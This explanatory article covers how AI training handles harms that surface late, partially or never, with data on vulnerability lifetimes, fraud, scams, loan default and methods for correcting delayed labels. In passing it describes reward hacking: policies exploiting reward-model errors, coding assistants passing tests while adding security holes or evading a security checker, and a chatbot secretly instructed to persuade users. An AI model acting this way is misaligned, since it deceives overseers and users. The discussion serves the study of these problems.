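# Training AI systems when harms show up late, partially, or never

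## How AI systems learn from harm, and how the signal goes missing

In machine learning, developers build software by adjusting it based on examples or feedback instead of writing out the rules by hand. The result is a model, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a request to fix a bug, into an output, such as an edited file. Training changes those numbers a little at a time so that outputs that scored well become more likely and those that scored badly become less likely. The model can learn about harm only through that score, so training makes harmful outputs more likely if they score well.

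Many harms normally show up late, partially, or never. A coding assistant writes a change with a security hole that nobody notices for years. A lender's model rejects an applicant who would have repaid, and nobody ever finds out. A chatbot repeats a false claim, and a reader acts on it without telling anyone. Training goes ahead with whatever evidence is available at the time.

### Where a harm would enter training

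In supervised learning, the trainer collects past cases, attaches the right answer to each, and adjusts the model until its predictions match. The attached answer is the label. For harm, a label is a record of whether an action turned out harmful, written as $y = 1$ for yes and $y = 0$ for no. Suppose a model reads a code change and gives a probability $p$ that the change hides a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could use. A standard measure of its error is

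$$\text{loss} = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

and training lowers the average loss over all the cases. Harm enters through $y$ and nowhere else. Take a change that does hide a vulnerability, and a model that rightly gives it $p = 0.9$. With the correct label the loss is 0.11. If the flaw has not surfaced and the trainer has filed the change as harmless, the loss is 2.30, and training pushes the model away from the right answer. Such an entry, a harmful action recorded as harmless because its harm has not surfaced or never will, is a false negative label. It is worse than a gap in the data, since a missing case leaves the model where it was and a false negative label moves it the wrong way.

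Language models go through a second kind of supervised learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how trainers take a model that can already predict text and train it to imitate high-quality demonstrations that people have written. The data has no column marked "harm". A demonstration counts as good because somebody put it in the set, and if it contains a flaw that nobody noticed, the model imitates the flaw too.

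Reinforcement learning does without right answers. The system acts and receives a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The rule by which the system chooses its actions, usually a trained model, is its policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A harm enters as a penalty, which is a negative reward. On paper the sum has room for a penalty that comes late. But many methods for language models, as Liu, Shi and Sun note, cut the problem down to one prompt, one response and one reward, and treat each prompt as independent of the others. A penalty that turns up four years after the response then has nowhere to go, unless somebody returns to the original number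 and changes it.

A coding assistant's reward often comes from running tests. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team takes real bug fixes from GitHub and checks that a set of tests fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code. The assistant then gets the broken code, attempts a repair, and earns its reward if the tests pass. The check shows that the tests can detect that one bug, but not that they can detect other flaws the assistant's repair might introduce, so a change that fixes the bug and opens a security hole elsewhere can earn the full reward. The Qwen Team calls a bad solution that passes the tests a "false positive", though as a record of harm it is a false negative. *AuraForge* (2026), a system that generates security tests for training coding agents, starts from the observation that working code is not necessarily secure, and that people have moved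 from reading code line by line to judging whether the result works.

Most of what a chatbot does has no test suite at all, so trainers ask people. Human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts it, and training needs a great many of them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this with a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict the ratings. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each response a score $r$, and trainers fit the scores to the raters' choices with the formula

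$$P(\text{rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the rater picks A, and a lead of two points means 88%. Only the difference matters, so nobody has to give consistent marks out of ten. The policy then trains against the reward model's score in place of a human's. Left at that, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors, so trainers usually subtract a term for straying from the model they started with:

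$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart their responses are, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to penalize that distance.

In RLHF, a harm can affect training only through a rater's comparison of two responses. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) attributes RLHF's usefulness to people being able to judge a complex answer more easily than they can write one. That advantage disappears when the answer contains a well-hidden vulnerability or a plausible falsehood. A rater who cannot see the flaw picks the tidier code, and the reward model learns to favor tidiness in every response it scores from then on. The KL term does not prevent this, because the starting model may well write the same flaw.

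### Late, partial and missing records

The mildest failure is that the signal arrives late. Label delay is the time between an action and when its harm is recorded. Tests of systems that learn from a stream of cases usually assume this delay is zero. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) drops that assumption and puts each case in a queue with the model's prediction. When the true label arrives, the case leaves the queue and the model trains on it. Until then, the model keeps making predictions without having learned from that case.

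When the outcome being tracked is harm, most cases would stay in the queue forever, because no event confirms that a safe change is safe. So the trainer picks an observation window, a length of time after which an action with no recorded harm counts as harmless.

*Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) defines what a trainer can observe within a window. Let $Y$ be the true label, $D$ the delay and $W$ the window. The trainer sees an indicator $A$, which is 1 if the label arrived in time ($D \le W$) and 0 if it did not, and the product $Y \times A$. This product equals the true label when $A = 1$, but is always 0 when $A = 0$. The trainer therefore needs $A$ to distinguish a true label of 0 from a missing label. Recording a case as harmless because the window has closed in effect discards $A$, and every harm whose label has yet to arrive becomes a false negative.

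Because Gaikwad allows the delay $D$ to be infinite, the same notation separates two situations that people easily confuse and that look identical on the day the window closes. "Not yet known" means that $D$ is longer than the window but finite, so the record will eventually come, while "never known" means that $D$ is infinite.

A record can also be partial, meaning that it includes some harms and omits others, and the omissions are not random. Lending is the textbook example. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, banks never see repayment or default for the people they turn down, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) adds that the applicant must also accept the loan before an outcome can be recorded. The recorded outcome is again the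 true outcome multiplied by a 0 or a 1, but here people's decisions set the multiplier, and those decisions may depend on information that is not in the file. Waiting does not fill in the missing outcomes. Testing the model on past borrowers does not solve the problem either, because they were all selected in the same way. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* reports that researchers have found that tests on approved applicants misrepresent both the accuracy and the fairness of credit algorithms for all applicants as a group.

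Some harms never produce a usable label, because nobody observes them or because the damage is visible but nobody can establish which action caused it. Working out which earlier action deserves the penalty for a later outcome is called credit assignment. In software, one obstacle is that investigators may not find out how an attacker got in. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, says in its yearly report, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), that attackers got in through software flaws in 32% of cases, counting only those in which it could identify the way in.

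Even when a flaw is known, people may not know what wrote it, and training cannot penalize an AI assistant for a flaw that nobody can connect to it. By April 2026, according to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, researchers there had scanned more than 43,000 security advisories and confirmed 74 vulnerabilities that AI coding tools had introduced. They looked for the tools' signatures in each project's history, so the method finds nothing where somebody has removed the signature. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, similarly argues that if people cannot tell AI-written changes from human ones, those who use the code have no reliable way to establish where it came from.

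The distinctions carry over from code to lending and misinformation:

| | Not yet known | Never observed | Observed, cause unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A flaw sits in a released program until a researcher finds it three years later | The owner retires the program before anyone finds the flaw | Customer data leaks, and investigators cannot find the way in |
| Lending | A borrower approved this spring will default next year | A refused applicant would have repaid | A borrower defaults, and the bank cannot tell whether the loan, a later credit increase or a lost job was to blame |
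| Misinformation | Fact-checkers will disprove a chatbot's claim next month | A reader follows false medical advice, gets worse and tells nobody | A survey finds that a false belief has spread, but people met it in dozens of places |

Harms that are discovered late, never traced, or never observed need different remedies. Waiting is enough for a harm that is not yet known. Better records, such as a lasting mark on every AI-written change, could connect more of the visible damage to its cause. Neither helps with harms that nobody observes, so someone has to look for them or assume how many there are. That means assuming a detection probability, which is the chance that a harm is ever observed and traced to the action that caused it. If people notice half of all harms and can trace half of those, the detection probability is one in four, and three in four harms never reach training however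 long the trainer waits.

### A coding assistant with 200 hidden vulnerabilities

This example lets readers compare the methods on the same numbers. A coding assistant makes 10,000 changes to people's software, and 200 of them contain a hidden vulnerability. Each vulnerability takes an average of four years (1,460 days) to find. It counts as a harm even if no attacker ever uses it. The trainer does not know which 200 changes contain the vulnerabilities.

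These round numbers have some empirical support. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automated code checkers on public projects before and after 302,579 changes made by AI tools. They found that 5,142 of the changes, about 1.7%, introduced at least one security issue. That only roughly matches 200 in 10,000, because some of the flagged patterns are risky habits rather than holes that anyone could exploit today. When two of the researchers checked a sample of flagged issues of all kinds by hand, about one in seven was a false alarm. Such checkers also miss some issues.

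The four-year figure comes from *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), which measured the lifetimes of vulnerabilities in large open-source projects. Other measurements fall in the same general range. The average covers only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found and fixed, because the lifetime of a flaw that nobody finds can't be measured.

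### Six responses, and what oversight means

Trainers can respond to a missing signal in six ways. They can correct for labels that have not arrived, using what they know about how long harms take to appear. They can trace a harm back to the action that caused it and apply the penalty there. They can assume a detection probability for harms that nobody will observe, and test how much their conclusions depend on it. They can substitute a short-term measurement (a surrogate) or a trained model that scores each action for harm. They can predict or simulate an action's consequences and judge it by them. And they can relabel old actions when later evidence arrives, then train on the revised labels.

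All six fill a gap in the evidence with an estimate or an assumption, or leave it open until better evidence comes. The same gap makes human oversight difficult. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, includes in the term spotting inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override the system. An older definition, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) takes from Amodei and colleagues (2016), concerns making good use of limited human attention during training. Both require a person who can recognise bad behaviour on seeing it, and that ability is missing when a vulnerability takes four years to surface. Somebody may have full authority to shut the coding assistant down, see no recorded harms, and still be unable to tell whether it is safe or its harms have yet to appear. When harms come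 late, oversight therefore has to mean people's ability to tell whether the system is safe, since the power to intervene is of little use without it.

A method can improve the training signal and also weaken oversight. Suppose the trainer penalises the assistant whenever an automated security checker raises an alarm, and over time the alarms become rare. The assistant may now write safer code, or it may write flaws that the checker misses. An overseer who relies on the same checker cannot tell which.

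## How long harms take to surface, and how many are never traced

The four-year delay in the coding example, like any such figure, depends on which events mark its start and end and which harms are never counted. For software flaws, changing only the starting event can shorten the measured delay from three years to five weeks.

### Vulnerabilities in open-source software

Alexopoulos and colleagues measure the time from when flawed code is added to a project to when the fix is added. The end date is fairly easy to find, because projects keep a history of every change, or commit, and the fix for a publicly known vulnerability often carries its CVE number, an identifier from a shared public catalogue. The start date is harder to find, because nobody marks a commit as the one that introduced a vulnerability.

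The researchers estimated it by working backwards from the fix. A standard tool called git blame shows which earlier commit last changed a given line. They ran it on the lines that each fix removed and on lines next to the code it added, then averaged the dates:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{\sum_i b_i d_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the date of earlier commit $i$, and $b_i$ is the number of times the tool pointed to it. If the tool traces three lines to January 2015 and one to January 2019, the estimate is January 2016.

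The estimated date of origin for a single vulnerability can be wrong by years. When the researchers compared their estimates with 1,171 vulnerabilities of known origin, the errors had a standard deviation of more than 900 days. Errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, so the average estimated lifetime was only 117 days longer than the true average of 1,248 days. The method is therefore useful for estimating a project's average, but not for a trainer who wants to find and penalise the change that caused a particular flaw.

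Across 11 large projects, the average lifetime was 1,501 days and the median 1,078. Projects differed widely: the average was about two years for Chromium, the code base behind Google's Chrome browser, and about seven for OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution:

$$P(\text{fixed within } t \text{ days}) = 1 - e^{-t/1501}$$

A constant rate of discovery produces this pattern. A flaw that somebody will eventually find has about a 22% chance of being fixed in the next year, whether it is one month or six years old. In the data, a fifth of the vulnerabilities were gone after 376 days and half after 1,081, but the slowest tenth lasted more than 3,520 days, nearly ten years. If the coding assistant's flaws behaved the same way, a trainer who waited a year would learn of about a fifth of the 200.

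The researchers could link only 5,914 of the 11 projects' 11,959 catalogued vulnerabilities to a fix. The count also omits flaws that never received a CVE number and flaws that nobody found. Some flaws disappear before anyone recognises them. In one Linux case, a programmer introduced a memory error in 2015, and a code cleanup removed it about a year later with no mention of security. Six months after that, a new feature brought the error back, and developers fixed it within a month. If the error had not returned, it might never have been catalogued.

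A newer study, *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026), found even longer delays in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel project began issuing its own CVE numbers in February 2024, and it gives one to almost any fix for a weakness. The median time between the flawed commit and the fix was 1,976 days, or 5.4 years, and more than 89% of fixes took over a year. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the researchers counted a flaw once for each kernel version it appeared in and measured the delay until the fix reached that version. The median was 1,112 days in the newest version they studied and 2,677 in the oldest. Part of the delay is therefore the time taken to deliver a known fix to old software.

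The delay is much shorter when measured from a later starting point. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer et al., 2023) measured from the publication of a vulnerability's CVE entry or the first commit that mentioned its number, whichever came first, and found a median of 34 days to a fix. The study kept only cases that ended within a year, which lowers the median, but the gap between 34 days and 1,078 is probably too wide for that to explain it. Most of a vulnerability's life seems to pass before anyone knows about it. For training, the longer delay is the one that matters, because nobody can label a change as harmful until someone has found the flaw.

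All the fixes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured date from 2020 or earlier, so their four-year average predates AI-led bug hunting. AI audits could find flaws in new code sooner and still raise the measured average for some time, because each old flaw they uncover adds a long lifetime to the data. The researchers expected a similar pattern from fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, with lifetimes rising as fuzzers cleared out old flaws and then falling. They saw neither effect in Linux. In 2019, fuzzers were still finding flaws more than 13 years old in the kernel's USB drivers, two years after an earlier round of fuzzing there had found a batch of flaws. Searching code once, even with a good tool, therefore doesn't show that few flaws remain.

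### Issues in AI-written code

Liu and colleagues found 484,366 new issues in 302,579 commits written by AI tools, then checked whether the issues were still present in the latest version of each project. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still present.

The 22.7% survival rate covers all types of issue together, so it is not the rate for security issues alone. Of all the issues, 89.3% were code smells, which are signs that code will be hard to maintain, such as an unused variable or error handling so broad that it hides failures. The researchers found the issues with static analysis, which checks code against a set of rules without running it. There were 22,687 security issues, 4.7% of the total, across 1,643 projects. More than a third of those came from a single rule about file paths, which warns that an attacker might be able to reach files outside the intended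 folder. AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed.

Older issues were no less likely to survive than recent ones. About 21% of issues less than three months old remained, compared with about 23% of those more than nine months old. If they had disappeared as slowly as the vulnerabilities in the earlier study, about 94% would have lasted three months. Most of these issues apparently disappear quickly while a minority remain, although the age groups also come from different projects and periods. The speed is not surprising, because a maintainer can run the same checker and immediately see the same warning, which a hidden vulnerability would not trigger.

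An issue's disappearance is also weak evidence that anyone noticed it. Liu and colleagues counted an issue as gone if the checker no longer found it, so rewriting a file for another reason has the same effect as a deliberate repair. In the sample they checked by hand, the automated result for whether an issue had survived was right about 85% of the time. The study covers only commits that carry an AI tool's signature, with code in three programming languages, from public projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks).

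### Card fraud, scams and loan default

Payments have better records. When a cardholder disputes a charge, the dispute is tied to the exact payment, and the bank can reverse it in what is called a chargeback. For a model that approves or blocks payments, a dispute is close to an ideal label because it can be traced to one decision.

The card networks limit how late that label can be. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* lists a limit of 120 calendar days for every category of card fraud and 75 for payments that lacked proper authorisation. The limit normally runs from the date the payment is processed, but it can start later if the customer is waiting for goods. Visa's *Updates and clarifications to dispute rule language* describes a rule that gave customers of a bankrupt merchant 120 days from the last expected delivery date, but no more than 540 days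 after the payment. Visa was shortening this period for third-party gift cards, whose sellers faced possible disputes for a long time.

These deadlines do not show how long cardholders usually take to dispute a charge. Once the deadline passes, a fraud that the customer has not noticed can no longer become a chargeback, so its label in the training data goes from late to permanently missing. A trainer who waits 120 days will have almost every chargeback for ordinary card fraud and may wrongly conclude that the record of fraud is complete.

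Much fraud never reaches the card system. Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The largest losses went through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency, where card chargebacks do not apply. Many victims also never report their losses. People aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, but the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, estimated that they actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. Reports therefore covered between 3% and 24% of the money lost, so a trainer correcting for the missing losses would have to multiply the reported ones by between 4 and 34, depending on which estimate was right.

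Loan default has a clear definition but no typical delay. Under the international rules of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a borrower is normally in default once a significant payment is more than 90 days overdue, or earlier if the bank decides that full repayment is unlikely. Somebody who misses the first monthly payment and never catches up defaults about four months after taking out the loan, but a borrower can also default in the twelfth year of a mortgage. A lender therefore can't be sure that a loan is good until the borrower makes the last payment.

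A bank sees nearly every default among the people it lends to, though it learns nothing about the applicants it refused. But a default measures the bank's loss rather than the harm to the borrower. A borrower who sells a car and skips meals to keep up the payments is recorded as a success, and nothing in those data trains a model to avoid making the same loan again.

### One point of opinion

The effects of what a chatbot tells people are much harder to see. A false claim may eventually get a dated correction, for instance from Community Notes, which lets users of X annotate misleading posts. But the correction does not show who believed the claim or what they did next. Researchers can measure changes in belief directly only if they set up a comparison in advance.

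*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used a chatbot that the researchers had built, which behaved normally for the first four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,422 of them to eight weeks with a chatbot that had secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others kept the normal chatbot, and at the end 632 of them had one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

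The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The experiment shows what a harm of this kind would look like in the data, although a change in opinion about basic income is not itself a harm.

The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from 1.6 points opposite the intended direction to 3.7 points in it, so the effect on this measure could be zero. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the shift was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to pass the researchers' planned one-sided test. The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone, because it brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Of the people assigned to it, 40% never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested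 topics to encourage it.

This study measured effects only from random assignment to the final survey, which 81% of participants completed. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small. A side experiment gives some idea of what they might have found. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the shift was 0.101. Waiting longer reveals more software vulnerabilities, but changes in opinion may shrink and become harder to detect.

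A standard formula gives the number of people a trial needs in each of two equal groups:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $p$ is the share of people who support the policy and $\delta$ is the shift to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size $\delta$. If half of people support the policy, detecting a 1-point shift ($\delta = 0.01$) requires 39,200 people in each group, or about 78,000 in all. A 21-point shift requires about 90 in each. Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting a shift half the size requires four times as many people.

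Good background data can reduce the number of respondents a study needs. Velez and colleagues had asked participants about basic income several times before the experiment, which let them remove some of the ordinary variation between people. Their estimate had a standard error of 1.36 points with 2,566 respondents. To detect a 1-point shift reliably, the standard error would have to fall to about 0.36, which takes roughly 14.5 times as many respondents, or 37,000. At the same response rate, that would mean enrolling about 46,000 people.

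In ordinary use, the average effect would be smaller because a chatbot would influence only some of its users on a given subject. Suppose it shifts opinion by 1 point among the people it reaches, but reaches only one user in ten. The average shift is then a tenth of a point, and the required sample under the simple formula is 3.9 million people in each group. Low exposure is realistic. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in which elections and voting accounted for about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026.

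A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a trial that large and learn whether an instruction changed opinion on average, but it still could not trace the change to a particular answer. Taken at face value, a 1-point shift means that about 12 of the roughly 1,150 people in the covert group who took the final survey changed position. The chatbot had mentioned basic income in some 3,100 conversations. Other people moved in both directions for their own reasons, so nobody can tell which 12 changed their minds because of the chatbot, or which conversations deserve a penalty.

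The table brings the domains together. "Unknown" means that the figures above do not settle the matter.

| Harm | Typical delay | Share observed | Ease of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability in a large open-source project | Median about 3 years and average about 4, from flawed code to fix | Unknown | Hard: automatic estimates of when a flaw began can be years out |
| Security issue in AI-written code | None if a checker has a rule for it; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Easy if the commit carries the AI tool's signature |
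| Card fraud | Usually at most 120 days to dispute; typical delay unknown | Unknown | Easy: a chargeback names the payment |
| Scam against a person aged 60 or over | Unknown | About 3% to 24% of the money lost | Unknown |
| Loan default | At least about 4 months; no single typical figure | Nearly all among approved borrowers, none among refused applicants | Easy to link to a loan, hard to link to a cause |
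| Covert persuasion by a chatbot | Unknown; the effect may fade | Unknown, and close to zero without a trial | A large trial can implicate an instruction, but not a single answer |

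## Correcting for labels that have not arrived yet

Researchers call the problem of late labels delayed feedback, and most methods for handling it come from online advertising. Many advertisers pay only when a click on an ad leads to a purchase, so the company that places the ads has to predict how likely each click is to lead to one. The purchase may come within a minute or three weeks later, and until then the click looks the same as one that will never lead to a purchase. Similarly, a code change with an undiscovered flaw looks the same as a safe one, so the methods also apply to code changes if a discovered flaw takes the place of the purchase.

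### How long to wait

The simplest remedy is a longer observation window. Much of the research uses a public dataset of click records from Criteo, an advertising company. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction*, report that 42% of the purchases in this dataset came within half an hour of the click, 61% within a day and 81% within a week. The rest took up to 30 days, after which a purchase no longer counts towards the click. A trainer who waits one day before labelling therefore gives false negative labels to 39% of the clicks that lead to a purchase, while one who waits 30 days gives none.

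Waiting for labels leaves the model out of date. Advertisers start new campaigns all the time, and a model that waits 30 days for its labels has no training data on any campaign younger than that. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana et al., 2019) found that at Twitter, even a five-minute delay in updating the model could badly damage its performance. With a coding assistant, the policy itself goes out of date, so by the time the labels are accurate, they describe changes written by a version that the developer replaced long ago. Criteo's records contain 95% of the purchases after three weeks, but if the assistant's flaws surface at a constant rate and take four years on average, it takes 12 years for 95% of them to surface.

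A moderate waiting window can work well. In *Follow the Prophet*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2021) tested several published corrections on three advertising datasets, and none beat simply waiting with a tuned window. Their own method did. It trains one model for each of several windows, ranging from a day to a month on the Criteo dataset, and another model that weights their predictions for each click. Gaikwad showed theoretically that a moderate window can beat taking labels immediately if data collection has to stop on a fixed date.

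Tuning the window only finds the best compromise. The other methods use new actions immediately and try to adjust for the labels that are still missing.

### Chapelle's delay model

Most later work starts from Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), which jointly estimates whether an outcome will ever happen and how long it will take if it does. To apply this to harms, let $x$ be what the trainer knows about an action when it happens, such as the programming language and the files that a code change touches. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the action is harmful, and $\lambda(x)$ the daily rate at which such harms surface, so that the average delay is $1/\lambda(x)$ days. The formulas below shorten these to $p$ and $\lambda$.

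Suppose a flaw surfaces $d$ days after the change. The change must have been harmful, which has probability $p$. Nobody can have found the flaw in the first $d$ days, which has probability $\exp(-\lambda d)$, and then somebody found it, which happens at rate $\lambda$. Multiplying the three gives this action's contribution to the likelihood, meaning how probable the model makes the records that the trainer actually has:

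$$p\,\lambda\,\exp(-\lambda d)$$

Now suppose that $e$ days have passed and nobody has reported anything. Either the change is harmless, with probability $1-p$, or it is harmful and the harm takes longer than $e$ days to surface, with probability $p\exp(-\lambda e)$. Either would leave the record empty, so the two add up:

$$1 - p + p\,\exp(-\lambda e)$$

On the first day, $e = 0$ and the sum is exactly 1 whatever $p$ may be, so an empty record carries no information. As the years pass, the last term shrinks towards zero and leaves $1-p$, the usual probability of a negative label. An old action with no recorded harm therefore counts as almost fully harmless, and a new one hardly counts at all. Training chooses $p$ and $\lambda$ to minimise

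$$-\sum_{\text{harm recorded}}\left[\ln p + \ln\lambda - \lambda d\right] \;-\; \sum_{\text{nothing recorded}}\ln\left[1-p+p\exp(-\lambda e)\right]$$

and the trainer then keeps the model of $p$ and discards the model of the delay.

The same two terms give the chance that an action with a clean record is harmful after all:

$$\frac{p\exp(-\lambda e)}{1-p+p\exp(-\lambda e)}$$

For the coding assistant, with $p$ at 2% and an average delay of four years, the chance is still 1.9% after 90 days, 0.7% after four years, and 0.2% after ten. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) alternates between computing this chance for every click without a purchase and refitting the model with each such click counted as partly a purchase and partly not. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

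The weak point is the assumption that delays follow an exponential curve. Yoshikawa and Imai note that real delays are often not exponential and tend to rise and fall in cycles, so their method estimates the shape from the data. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues at Google, 2021) describes delays that differ between advertisers, have long tails, often fit no standard curve and can change over time.

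In *Display advertising*, Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017) tested what happens when the assumed curve is wrong. In simulations with truly exponential delays, Chapelle's model gave the least biased estimates of any method without access to future data. When the researchers drew the delays from a Weibull distribution, which lets the rate of purchases rise or fall as a click ages, the bias did not go away with more data. The model also did poorly when delays were long and purchases rare, as is usual with harms. On Criteo's real records, it had trouble converging during the first two weeks, when few purchases had arrived. Chen and colleagues had similar trouble on a much larger dataset and left the model out of their comparison.

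Safari and colleagues proposed a correction that needs less computation. They first fit an ordinary model that ignores the delay, then raise its estimates based on the share of purchases that should have arrived by each click's age. In the simulations, this removed nearly all the bias by the second month, even when they assumed the wrong delay curve. But the delays averaged between two and seven days and the simulated records covered two months, so most purchases had already arrived and there was little left to correct.

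### Entering positives a second time

Ktena and colleagues wanted a model that learns from every ad as soon as Twitter shows it. They predicted clicks on video ads, and clicks usually come sooner than purchases. Every ad went into the training data straight away with a negative label. If the user later clicked, the same ad went in again with a positive label.

This makes the share of positives too low, by an amount that is easy to work out. Out of $N$ ads, all $N$ enter as negatives, and $pN$ of them enter again as positives. The share of positives in the stream is

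$$b = \frac{pN}{N + pN} = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{b}{1-b}$$

If users click on 20 ads out of 100, the stream holds 120 entries and 20 positives, a share of 16.7%. The trainer can let the model learn this distorted share and convert its predictions afterwards by dividing the positive share by the negative share, since 0.167 divided by 0.833 gives the true rate of 20%. Fake-negative weighting instead corrects the training itself by counting each positive $1+p$ times and each negative $(1-p)(1+p)$ times, which restores the true proportions. The true click probability $p$ isn't known in advance, so the trainer uses the model's current estimate, and Ktena and colleagues show that this still pushes the estimate towards the true value.

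In a one-week test on live traffic, both versions earned about 55% more revenue per thousand ad requests than a model that treated the early labels as final, and the click rate rose by about 23%. But on Criteo's records, with a simple model, the best correction scored almost the same as ignoring the delay.

The formula corrects for entering positives twice, but not for positives that have not arrived. Ninety days after the coding assistant's 10,000 changes, the stream would hold 10,000 negatives and the 12 or so flaws found by then. The inversion gives 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%, when the true rate is 2%. Twitter could ignore this because most of its clicks came within hours. If a stream ran for decades, flaws from old changes would eventually arrive about as fast as the assistant wrote new ones, and the overall rate would look right, but the arriving flaws would come from versions of the assistant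 that nobody uses any more.

### Defer, DEFUSE and ULC

*Real Negatives Matter* (Gu, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) found that entering only the positives twice changes the mix of cases in the training data. If people on phones buy more often, for example, phone users are overrepresented. The paper's method, Defer, enters every click twice, first after a short wait with whatever label it has by then, and again with its final label. Let $p$ be the chance that a click leads to a purchase, and $q$ the chance that it leads to one after the first entry. The first entry for such a late purchase is wrongly labeled negative, so the share of positives in the stream is $p - q/2$. Defer corrects for this by multiplying the weight of each positive by $p/(p - q/2)$ and of each negative by $(1-p)/(1-p+q/2)$. A second model estimates $q$.

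DEFUSE, from Chen and colleagues, addresses a flaw in this kind of weighting. The weighting changes how much a false negative counts, but still treats it as a click that led to nothing, which pushes the model the wrong way. DEFUSE trains a helper model to estimate the chance that a click with no purchase so far will lead to one later. Each such click then counts partly as a positive and partly as a negative.

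ULC does something similar for trainers who rebuild the model from all their data every day or week. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction*, pretend that their data ended earlier than it did, with a gap of about a week working best on Criteo's records. They take the clicks that had not led to a purchase by the pretend deadline, see which ones did so before the real deadline, and train a model to predict which. That model then estimates the chance $w$ that a click without a purchase today will still lead to one, and its loss becomes

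$$-\left[\,w\ln f + (1-w)\ln(1-f)\,\right]$$

where $f$ is the main model's prediction. If $w$ is right, the average loss equals the loss with the true labels.

The researchers measured accuracy by how often a model ranks a randomly chosen click that led to a purchase above one that did not. The table shows how much of the accuracy gap each method closed between a baseline model and a model trained on the true labels, which no real trainer would have yet. The baseline for Defer and DEFUSE is a model that stopped learning when the test began, and the baseline for ULC is a model trained on the uncorrected labels.

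| Method | Data | Gap closed | Best earlier method in the same test | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | Criteo | 90% | 84% | None |
| Defer | Alibaba's ads on Taobao, a shopping app | 88% | 81% | Conversion rate up 8.5% against a model without updates |
| DEFUSE | Criteo | 52% | 46% | None |
| DEFUSE, two-part version | Taobao | 66% | 52% | Conversion rate up 2.28% |
| ULC | Criteo | 78% on average over four types of model | 48% | None |

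The live tests counted only outcomes within a day of the click, and the outcome in Defer's test was only adding an item to the shopping cart. The rows are also hard to compare. When Chen and colleagues ran Defer on Criteo's records, it closed 39% of the gap instead of 90%, probably in part because their baseline was stronger. Still, each method beat its rivals in its own authors' tests, so the corrections seem to help when most labels arrive within days.

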